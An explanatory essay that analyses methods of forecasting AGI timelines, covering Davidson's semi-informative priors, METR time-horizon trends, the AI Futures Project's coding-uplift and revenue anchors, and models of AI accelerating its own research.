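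The same difficulty affects forecasts of the years ahead. If training computation grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, research accounts for 53% of the progress in orders of magnitude. If a shortage of money or chips slows the growth in computation to 1.5-fold a year and efficiency keeps growing sixfold, research accounts for 82%. The forecast is then mostly a prediction about research, even though it is expressed in arithmetic operations.

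This method also needs an assumption about how many improvements researchers have left to find. Epoch AI's Direct Approach states this assumption as a limit on how far algorithms can improve on those of 2023. The median limit is about 5.2 orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI took the range from an internal poll. At sixfold a year, algorithms would reach the median limit in less than seven years, so the limit could determine whether AGI arrives around 2030 or only after much larger training runs. The people polled had to judge how much useful research remains, which is what Hanson had asked his experts.

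## Forecasting from past effort without estimating what is left

A forecaster can also work only from how long people have tried to build AGI, without estimating how much research remains. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference and the usual starting date for AI research. Every year this person learns how many researchers work on AI, how much computation they use, and whether anyone has built AGI, but never learns what AI systems can do. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

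Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He chose 2036 as the date for his forecast because Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that transformative AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 8%, and other inputs he finds plausible give estimates from 1% to 18%.

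### Laplace's rule of succession

The method treats AI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance *p* of producing AGI. Pierre-Simon Laplace studied this kind of problem when he asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. Before counting any trials, he treated every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If all *N* trials so far have failed, his rule of succession gives the next one a 1/(*N* + 2) chance of success. This is the share of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real trials.

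By the end of 2020 AI researchers had failed for 64 years, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. To get the chance for the next *n* years, we multiply the yearly chances of failure and subtract the product from one. Neighbouring terms cancel:

$$P = 1-\frac{N+1}{N+2}\cdot\frac{N+2}{N+3}\cdots\frac{N+n}{N+n+1} = \frac{n}{N+n+1}$$

For the 16 years to the end of 2036 this is 16/81, or about 20%.

Davidson considers that figure too high because the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, and some of the same optimism remains in the figure for 2036. The early figures also depend on the arbitrary choice of a year as the length of a trial. If a trial lasts a month instead, the chance for the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%.

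### The first-trial probability

Davidson's repair is to keep the imaginary success and add more imaginary failures. Let *b* be their number. The chance of success on the very first trial, which he calls the first-trial probability, is then 1/(*b* + 1), so

$$b = \frac{1}{\text{first-trial probability}} - 1$$

After *N* real failures, the next trial fails with probability (*b* + *N*)/(*b* + *N* + 1). Multiplying *n* of these terms gives (*b* + *N*)/(*b* + *N* + *n*), and the chance of at least one success is

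$$P = \frac{n}{b+N+n}$$

Laplace's rule is the case where *b* is 1. The new rule also solves the problem with units. Switching from years to months multiplies *N* and *n* by twelve, and a forecaster whose view of the difficulty hasn't changed will also multiply *b* by twelve, so the fraction stays the same.

Davidson's preferred first-trial probability is 1/300, so *b* is 299. Epoch AI's explainer *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) counts 65 failed years up to 2021, which leaves 15 until 2036. The chance is then 15/(299 + 65 + 15), or 4.0%. Davidson counts 64 failed years and 16 to come, and gets 16/379, or 4.2%. The formula also reproduces his results for other first-trial probabilities.

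| First-trial probability | Date with even odds, as seen from 1956 | Chance within the first 100 years | Chance by 2036, given no AGI by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 2005 | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 2055 | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 2255 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 2955 | 9% | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 4955 | 3% | 0.5% |

If *b* is close to zero, so that past failure is the only reason for doubt, the formula gives a 16/80, or 20%, chance of AGI by 2036. People often argue that AGI must be far off because researchers have tried for so long without success, but to get below about 5%, a forecaster must also have expected in 1956 that AGI would probably take centuries.

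The number of imaginary successes, which can also vary, controls how fast failures lower the estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 trials fail. With one imaginary success the yearly chance falls to 1/150, with a tenth of a success it falls to 1/600, and with ten it falls only to 1/105. Davidson found the last two results unreasonable and preferred values between a half and one. The choice within that range makes little difference. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, using a half instead of one lowers the chance by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

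### Choosing the reference class and the start date

The first-trial probability matters most, and nobody can observe it. Davidson estimated it from reference classes, meaning groups of past or present projects that resemble AGI in some way.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000, with 1/300 as a cautious estimate and 1/50 as an optimistic one | Eleven past successes took a median of 75 years, though a list of successes is a biased sample |
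| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | If ten such projects are under way, a higher figure would predict too many successes per decade |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | History contains perhaps two |

He also used the rate at which mathematicians settle notable conjectures, which suggests about 1/170, but considered it the least relevant of the four. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, though he calls all the arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

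Reviewers proposed other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, hard business problems, and the time from the first idea of a technology to a working version. Davidson was unsure what first-trial probabilities these would give. Somebody who compares AGI with immortality will choose a much lower figure than somebody who compares it with powered flight, and the formula provides no way to choose between the two figures. Epoch AI calls the choice of reference classes one of the most important parts of the framework.

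The choice of start date also affects the forecast. Counting from 2000, when a brain's worth of computing power first became affordable, raises the central figure from 4.2% to 4.8%. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the same change raises the chance by 2036 from 12% to 19%. The effect is larger because past failures reduce a high starting probability more. One could also count from about 5000 BC, arguing that people have tried to automate their work since then. That gives about 7,000 failed years and lowers the chance by 2036 to 0.2%. But ancient societies made little technical progress in a typical year. If each year counts in proportion to the progress made in it, all the time before 1956 amounts to only 139 trials, and the central figure is 3.1%.

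### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which a hundred people work on AI is a weaker test than a year in which a hundred thousand do. In a second version of the model, a trial is therefore a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI.

The reason for using percentages comes from a standard economic model of research. Let *A* be the level of AI technology, *L* the number of researchers, *R* the total of researcher-years so far and *δ* a constant. The exponent *φ* describes whether earlier progress makes further progress easier or harder:

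$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L A^{\varphi}, \quad \varphi < 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad A \propto R^{\,1/(1-\varphi)}$$

Each 1% increase in *R* therefore raises *A* by a fixed percentage, which is about 2% if *φ* is one half. Davidson also assumes that every 1% rise in *A* has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. If he had assumed this of each researcher-year instead, nearly all the probability would have fallen within one or two orders of magnitude of effort, which he thought far too confident.

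To carry over the first-trial probability, he assumed that the calendar-year forecast would be right for a field growing at a typical rate, which he took to be 4.3% a year, the average growth in American research effort from 1930 to 2014. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year, so he counted each year of AI research as roughly 2.5 typical years. The 64 failures become 160 and the 16 years to come become 40, so the formula gives 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%. Other estimates of growth in the number of AI researchers ranged from 3% to 21% a year, which would give probabilities between 3% and 11%.

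In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run so far. This requires an exchange rate between research and computation, which Davidson took from the study of image classifiers that Cotra also used. In that study, the computation needed for a fixed result halved about 5.5 times while total researcher-years roughly doubled. He concedes that this evidence is "not strictly allowed" in a project meant to exclude the details of AI research. With an exchange rate of five, the chance by 2036 is 7% if the largest training run then costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion.

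He also tried three variants that borrow figures from biology. The simplest starts at 10^21 operations, enough to run a human brain for two weeks, and ends at 10^41, the estimate for evolution:

1. It reserves a 20% chance for requirements above 10^41 and spreads the other 80% evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude, which gives 4% to each.
2. GPT-3 had already ruled out about 2.7 of these orders, which raises the figure for each remaining one to about 4.5%.
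3. If training runs grow by another 3.3 orders by 2036, the chance of AGI is 15%. If they grow by 6.3 orders, it is 28%.

The table shows how the choice of trial affects the chance of AGI by 2036.

| One trial is | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more training computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

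For his overall estimate, Davidson gave each kind of trial an initial weight of 30% and reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built. He then shifted weight towards the versions under which the failure to build AGI by 2020 was most likely. This gives a probability of AGI of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with a range for 2100 from 5% to 35%.

Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), written about a draft, opens with a general complaint about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions, making readers dig for them. The compute version is an example, since readers have to trace its answer through a reference class, a typical growth rate, an exchange rate and a forecast of spending. But Davidson listed these inputs in tables and published a tool that lets readers change them.

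### The requirement inside the rule

The method avoids the most direct kind of circularity because it doesn't require an estimate of how much research remains. The first-trial probability can come from how long other technologies took to develop, which someone with no opinion about AI could look up.

But the rule still assumes something about how much effort AGI needs. From the standpoint of 1956, the probability that AGI needs more than *n* years of effort is *b*/(*b* + *n*). With *b* at 299, the median requirement is 299 years, and an 80% interval runs from 33 years to about 2,700. Davidson points out that readers can drop the trials and treat the model as a probability distribution over the total input that AGI needs. Each failed year then rules out one more of the smaller totals. This expresses ignorance honestly, but the result depends on how the forecaster spreads the probability, as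 it did for Benson-Tilsen and Demski.

In the calendar-year version, the input and the output are both probabilities of success by a given date. The cautious estimate of 1/300 amounts to a judgement that a field like AI has a 25% chance of success within its first century, which means by 2056. The formula converts this into a 4% chance by 2036. The forecast wouldn't change if AI research suddenly went twice as fast, so in the terms used earlier, this version expresses a belief about the date but not about the distance. The versions based on researchers and computation do respond to a change in effort.

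The method also lets a forecaster adjust the inputs until the result looks right. Davidson acknowledges that he sometimes used his sense of a reasonable probability for a given year to constrain the inputs, and looked for a balance between the two. He defends the method by saying that several weak arguments from different reference classes can together narrow the range. They narrowed the first-trial probability to a range spanning a factor of ten, which leaves a factor of six in the forecast for 2036.

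The judgements are also too coarse to distinguish between milestones. Davidson considered whether the same method would have given similar dates for a grandmaster-level chess program, AGI and superintelligence. He replied that a forecaster can choose different reference classes for each, but conceded that these choices may not reflect small changes in definition. Another objection was that the rule would assign a fair chance to somebody finding the philosopher's stone. He replied similarly that alchemy calls for an earlier start date, a lower first-trial probability and more weight on impossibility. Both replies keep the formula but make its forecasts depend more on the forecaster's choice of inputs.

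### The evidence left out

Assuming a constant chance per trial is unrealistic, since AGI was less likely in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson tested models in which AGI needs several separate achievements. If the chance of success within the first century stays at 25%, requiring two achievements raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9%. The changes are small because the isolated forecaster doesn't know how many achievements researchers have already made, and there may be only one left.

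Knowing how many achievements are still outstanding would change the forecast far more than refining the first-trial probability. Under Laplace's rule, one outstanding achievement that researchers have pursued since 1956 has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. If two independent achievements are outstanding, and researchers have pursued both since 1956, the chance that both arrive by 2036 is 4%. For three, it is 0.8%.

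Davidson answers that he left such evidence out on purpose. He offers the result as a starting point for readers to raise or lower after looking at what AI can do. In 2021 he expected this adjustment to lower the chance of AGI within the next few years, because AI systems were then so far from it. If the isolated forecaster also learns that no AGI arrived by 2025, the central estimate for 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6%.

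Forecasters who do look at AI's abilities have moved the other way. The gap was already wide in 2022, when Epoch AI compared several models with a weighted average of judgement-based forecasts.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| A model based on how often economic growth has changed its pace | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| Bio Anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% |
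| Judgement-based forecasts | 25% | 57% | 88% |

Davidson's model and Bio Anchors give nearly the same forecast for 2030 but very different ones for 2050. Bio Anchors sets a fixed requirement that growing computing power will probably meet, whereas a model based on past failures, like Davidson's, always leaves a large chance that the task will take centuries.

The early-2026 Metaculus median of about 2033 implies a better than even chance by 2036. Metaculus users may have a somewhat easier milestone in mind than Davidson's, but that is unlikely to explain a gap between 4.6% and more than 50%. To move from 4.6% to even odds, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 21 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

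The calendar-year rule can't take such evidence into account, because every year without AGI lowers its estimate, whatever else happened in that year. At the end of 2026, with 70 failures and ten years to go, it gives 10/379, or 2.6%. Its median date also moves two years later with each year that passes. In the variant that spreads probability between 10^21 and 10^41 operations, a training run of 10^26 operations has ruled out five of the 20 orders of magnitude, which leaves 5% for each of the others. If training computation kept growing fivefold a year until 2036, it would cover seven more orders of magnitude, and the chance of AGI would be 35%. Two versions of the same approach, given the same failure to build AGI, differ by a factor of 13. Most of that difference comes from the choice of unit and from an endpoint taken from biology.

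## Setting the finish line in measurable units

A forecaster can avoid taking an endpoint from biology by choosing a milestone on a scale that people already measure. If the milestone's definition corresponds to a known point on that scale, the forecaster only has to extend the trend to that point. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has tried this with three scales: time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI for which the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

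### The time-horizon trend

METR introduced time horizons in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It runs each model six times on every task, then fits a curve to the results. The tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can usually score them. The contractors who provide the human times lack an employee's background knowledge, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire. Success varies a lot between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

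METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the test from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimated time horizon still doubled every seven months over the long run, but its estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Ten more doublings would take three years at the old post-2024 rate and about two years and five months at the new one, a difference that comes mainly from METR's choice of tasks.

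The long tasks are also the hardest to calibrate. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated how long the others would take. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes, or about two doublings.

METR published another update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR also tested work that depends on judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also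 did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### From a horizon to a requirement

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) turns this trend into a compute requirement:

1. It relates the time horizon to effective compute, so that the trend doesn't depend on the calendar.
2. The forecaster chooses the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and the trend gives the effective compute required to reach it.
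3. The model projects effective compute from the growth of computing power, research staff and AI's own contribution to research.
4. The Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches the requirement.

The second step, deciding what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, is the weak one. Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability would be enough, or whether it would take a hundred years. A hundred years is 1,200 times as long as a month, so the gap is 10.2 doublings, or about three years at the recent pace and six at the long-run pace. By August 2026 the team was unsure whether any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder.

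Forecasters also disagree about the shape of the trend. With Kokotajlo's other inputs fixed, replacing an accelerating trend with an exponential one moved the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. If the time horizon doubled every four months, the exponential trend gave 2030. Thomas Kwa had warned that the shape alone could move the date by two decades. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, he suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined to settle the question of shape.

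*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) gives a reason to think that more data may not help. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but no measure of AI ability has units like that. Nobody knows whether going from one week to two is as large an advance as going from one year to two, so whoever sets the shape parameter has to assume an answer.

The same AI can also have very different horizons on different kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are around 20 times longer on easy-to-check software tasks than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a far larger shortfall on real work. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times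 the horizon OpenAI measured internally and 41 times Google's.

An Automated Coder has to do the company's real work, so the size of this gap matters. A 2.5-fold gap is 1.3 doublings, or about five months at the recent pace, and a 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 18 months. If the gap were constant, a forecaster could raise the required horizon to allow for it. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have on METR's trend. If he is right, the horizon that an Automated Coder needs on METR's tasks keeps getting longer.

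### Coding uplift

In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought coding uplift would be a much better trend to extend if someone published a good study of it every six months. Eight months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) adopted it in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* with much less data than that. They preferred uplift because they were more confident about what level corresponds to an Automated Coder, and because the shape of the trend matters less.

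An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the team extends the amount above 1. Let *U*₀ be the present uplift, *U** the uplift at the milestone and *D* the time in which uplift minus 1 doubles. Then

$$\text{wait} = D\,\log_2\frac{U^{*}-1}{U_0-1}$$

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2x, that uplift minus 1 would double every five months, and that the Automated Coder would arrive when uplift reached 20x. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Uplift would reach 3x after five months, 5x after ten, 9x after fifteen and 17x after twenty, and the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

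Errors in the milestone now matter much less. Moving it from 20x to 32x adds 0.7 doublings, which is under four months, and the difference between 10x and 100x is about 17 months. But if the present uplift is 1.2x instead of 2x, uplift minus 1 starts at 0.2 and needs 6.57 doublings to reach 20x, which adds about a year. Most of the uncertainty is now in the present uplift rather than the milestone. This is an advantage because researchers can study today's engineers, but not those who will work alongside an Automated Coder.

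The formula also passes the circularity test described earlier. If uplift minus 1 turned out to double every two and a half months, the wait would halve, and the forecaster would have no reason to raise the milestone above 20x to compensate.

However, the 20x figure doesn't follow directly from the definition. In the AI Futures Model, an AI is an Automated Coder when it would be as productive on its own as the company's engineers would be without AI. If people and AI were interchangeable, having both at that point would double the output. The milestone would then be an uplift of 2x, which Kokotajlo thinks companies have already reached.

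The milestone is higher because AI's abilities are uneven. An AI that writes code a hundred times faster than people but can't do a tenth of the job gets little finished alone, because every project needs the missing tenth. By the time its weakest skills are good enough for it to work alone, its best skills will be far beyond any human's, and it will make engineers who use it many times faster. The milestone therefore depends on how uneven the AI's abilities will be at that point. The median in the full model is 32x. The team lowered this to 20x for the simple formula because companies could use AI for coding even where it is less efficient than people.

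The trend also has to continue through the hardest part of the work. Suppose AI does some coding tasks almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. An uplift of 2x then means people still do half the work, and 20x means they do 5%. To go from 2x to 20x, AI has to take over nine tenths of the work that engineers still do now, presumably the work that has been hardest to automate.

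The full model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all coding tasks. It represents the automated share as an S-shaped curve that levels off above 100%, by default at 105%, a figure that Kwa calls somewhat arbitrary. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thinks uplift might grow more slowly if AI's technical skill improves faster than its judgement and trustworthiness, because engineers would then spend more time checking its work. He thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

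### How much AI helps now

Estimates of the present uplift vary widely. A METR study from February 2026 found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4x. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose judgement Kokotajlo respects, privately estimated 1.7x for all research and engineering work, which suggests a higher figure for coding alone. The table shows the wait implied by each estimate, with the milestone at 20x and a doubling time of five months.

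| Present uplift | Basis | Doublings to 20x | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | METR's study, low end | 8.89 | 44 months |
| 1.2x | METR's study, high end | 6.57 | 33 months |
| 1.7x | Greenblatt, all research and engineering | 4.76 | 24 months |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | 4.25 | 21 months |
| 4x | Anthropic staff survey | 2.66 | 13 months |

Anthropic's staff probably overestimate the benefit, as the forecasters acknowledge. The staff like the product and work for the company that sells it. They may also count work they wouldn't have bothered to do without AI. Someone who finishes four times as many tasks in a week isn't four times as productive if half of those tasks hardly mattered.

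The doubling time comes mostly from the same surveys. Staff reported an uplift of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4x with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. Uplift minus 1 had grown twelvefold, doubling every two months. Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its date, and correcting for this lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt both had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

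A constant exaggeration wouldn't affect the doubling time, because it cancels out of the growth rate. If staff always report three times the true gain, the real uplift in April was 2x, which happens to be Kokotajlo's figure. But the two surveys weren't alike, since the first figure was a median among people chosen for their heavy use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the second was a geometric mean. Small errors also matter a lot when the uplift is close to 1. If the true figure in 2025 was 1.5x instead of 1.25x, the corrected doubling time would be almost five months instead of 3.5.

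Randomised trials could avoid the bias in surveys, but they are getting harder to run because few engineers want to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by comparing two models. Participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random, and had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

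This ratio can't give the doubling time without an estimate of the older model's uplift. If Opus 4.6 gave an uplift of 1.2x on this task, Fable 5 gave 2.16x, and uplift minus 1 doubled 2.5 times between them. If Opus 4.6 gave 3x, Fable 5 gave 5.4x, and uplift minus 1 doubled only 1.1 times. A script's running time is also easy to measure, so the task is probably among those that suit AI best. Repeated trials of this kind could still provide much better data than two surveys, particularly if METR linked them to one comparison with engineers who had no AI.

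### Revenue

The third scale is the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer. The AI Futures Project relates revenue to Epoch AI's index of general capability. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters extend this relation and guess how much the leading company will be earning when it first has an Automated Coder.

Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it has little to do with the definition of the milestone. The forecasters have to guess how much customers would pay for an AI that meets the milestone, and when. If one forecaster expects the milestone at ten times the revenue that another does, their dates differ by a year if revenue grows tenfold annually, by 14 months if it grows sevenfold, and by 17 months if it grows fivefold.

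The growth rate is uncertain too. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected growth to slow soon and used median rates of five- to sevenfold. They noted that the relation leaves out profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, both of which affect revenue. The relation's main advantage over simply extrapolating revenue is that it can account for a slowdown in data-centre construction, or for AI that speeds up AI research.

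In December 2025 the team had tried a cruder version, without the index. Leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. If that growth continued, one of them would be earning $100 trillion a year, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Kokotajlo gave this method some weight but trusted it less than the model.

### Three anchors that agree

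In August 2026 the forecasters ran the model once with each of the three anchors and combined the results, giving uplift the most weight. The three runs gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that the methods had given "basically the same answer, independently", and became slightly more confident in it.

He explained that he had guessed the parameters without working out the dates in his head, and that the team calculated the results afterwards. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, but said they had done their best not to look at results while choosing parameters. The one exception they disclosed was that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters.

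Not looking at the result is a good rule, and few other forecasters in this field have described following one. It gives limited protection here, because anyone can see that going from 2x to 20x under the short uplift formula takes just over four doublings, or a little under two years at five months each. The forecasters also knew their own earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028, and his uplift parameters gave May 2028. He may simply have been consistent, but he had lengthened the doubling time from 3.5 months to five based on other people's impressions, and 3.5 months would have given November 2027.

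Like Cotra's biological anchors, the three anchors also share much of their method. Each sets a requirement in effective compute, and a single projection of effective compute converts all three requirements into dates. The model treats the Epoch index, which is currently growing by 15 points a year, as a rescaled version of effective compute. If that growth fell to 10 points a year, the wait would be about 50% longer for all three anchors. They also rely on the same assumptions about how much AI speeds up research.

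Shared errors make agreement between methods more likely and less informative. Suppose each of the three methods gives a date with a standard deviation of 18 months. If their errors are unrelated, the standard deviation is about 25 months for the difference between two dates and about 10 months for the average of all three. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, those figures become about 11 months and almost 17 months. Nobody has estimated the real correlation, so we can't tell from the agreement alone how much more confident Kokotajlo should have been.

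The three forecasters' own dates were much further apart. These are their final views on the Automated Coder in August 2026, after each had adjusted the model's output using their own judgement.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

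The forecasters used the same model and had access to the same evidence, yet their medians span 26 months. If the three anchors had agreed because only one answer fits the evidence, we would expect the forecasters using them to agree as well. The forecasts seem to have depended more on who made them than on which anchor was used.

### The November revision

Less than three months later, the team changed its forecasts sharply. The pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and METR had guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. In Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

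All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This milestone comes after the Automated Coder, for which Lifland's median in August had been January 2030. Close agreement between the anchors had given no warning of such a change, because none of them could reveal an error in their shared assumptions. The team listed possible explanations for the model's failure but couldn't decide between them.

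The November update again compares several methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November | February 2027 |
| Linear trend in research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the uplift gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
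| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

These dates are also close together, but several of the methods use METR's finding about Anthropic or Anthropic's own figures, so a mistake about that company would affect all of those methods. The finding is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when it includes models from other companies.

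The cause is also disputed. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. Anthropic may have had the same one-time gain from reasoning training a year later. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely cause. If either is right, AI's contribution was smaller than 1.7x, and the August model may have been less wrong than its authors now believe.

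### What independent anchors would need

Agreement between anchors would count as separate evidence only if different people set the parameters for each one, without seeing the others' dates. Using different people could change the results considerably, as it did when FutureSearch's forecasters worked through Lifland and Jurkovic's list of gaps. Each team would also need to publish its parameters, including the level at which it thinks the milestone falls, before running the model. Otherwise a team that got an unexpected date could find a good reason to revise the level.

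Each team would also need its own data. One could use METR's tasks, another randomised trials of uplift at several companies, and a third audited revenue. Each would extend its own trend to the milestone without relying on a shared projection of effective compute. A chip shortage could slow all three trends at once, so the dates would not be fully independent, but no one person's expectations could have shaped all of them.

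Disagreements between such teams could show up long before the milestone. Kokotajlo's August medians imply a coding uplift of 3x in mid-January 2027 and 5x in mid-June. If good trials measured a 2x uplift in June while horizons and revenue were still on trend, at least one of the three scales would be a poor measure of how close companies are to an Automated Coder.

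## When AI speeds up its own development

If AI speeds up AI research, as it seems to have done at Anthropic, forecasting AI progress can look circular. How fast AI improves depends on how fast researchers work, which now depends on how good AI already is, so the quantity being forecast appears on both sides of the equation.

However, the two sides refer to different times. The AI that exists in January affects February's research, which affects the AI that exists in March. This is a feedback loop between events in the world, like interest on a savings account, whereas an argument is circular when it uses a date to derive the estimate that then supports that date.

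Suppose a milestone lies four orders of magnitude of effective compute away. Progress runs at one order of magnitude a year today, and every order gained adds half an order a year to the speed. If *x* is the distance covered after *t* years, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 1 + \frac{x}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = 2\ln\left(1+\frac{x}{2}\right)$$

The four orders take 2.2 years instead of four. The forecaster needed today's speed, the strength of the feedback and the requirement, but no end date. An error in the requirement also changes the forecast less than it would at a constant speed. If the milestone is really eight orders away, the wait is 3.2 years, which is one year longer instead of four.

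### Kwa's two equations

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published a model of this loop as a research note for METR. Kwa wanted a model that was simpler than the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, and less sensitive to time horizons. Kwa's model has eight parameters and took about 15 hours to build and write up.

The first equation describes how fast software improves:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

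*S* is the efficiency of the algorithms, *L* the amount of human research labour, *C* the computing power and *f* the share of research tasks that AI can do. People leave those tasks to AI and concentrate on the rest, so the equation divides *L* by 1 − *f*. The exponents *α* and *ζ* give the returns to labour and computing power. Dividing both sides by *S* turns the left side into a percentage growth rate and leaves *S* to the power −*β* on the right, so *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If *β* is 0.5 and software becomes 100 times as efficient, researchers need ten times the research output to keep the same percentage growth.

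The second equation gives the automated share:

$$f = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v(\ln CS\,-\,\ln E)}}$$

*CS* is effective compute, and *E* is the amount at which AI can do half of the research tasks. The share of tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it. The automation velocity *v* sets how steep the curve is.

As in the earlier example of coding uplift, only the human part of the work takes time, so automating a fraction *f* of the work speeds up labour by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*), which is Amdahl's law. Most of the gain comes late, since going from 90% to 99% automation speeds up labour by a factor of ten, the same factor as going from zero to 90%.

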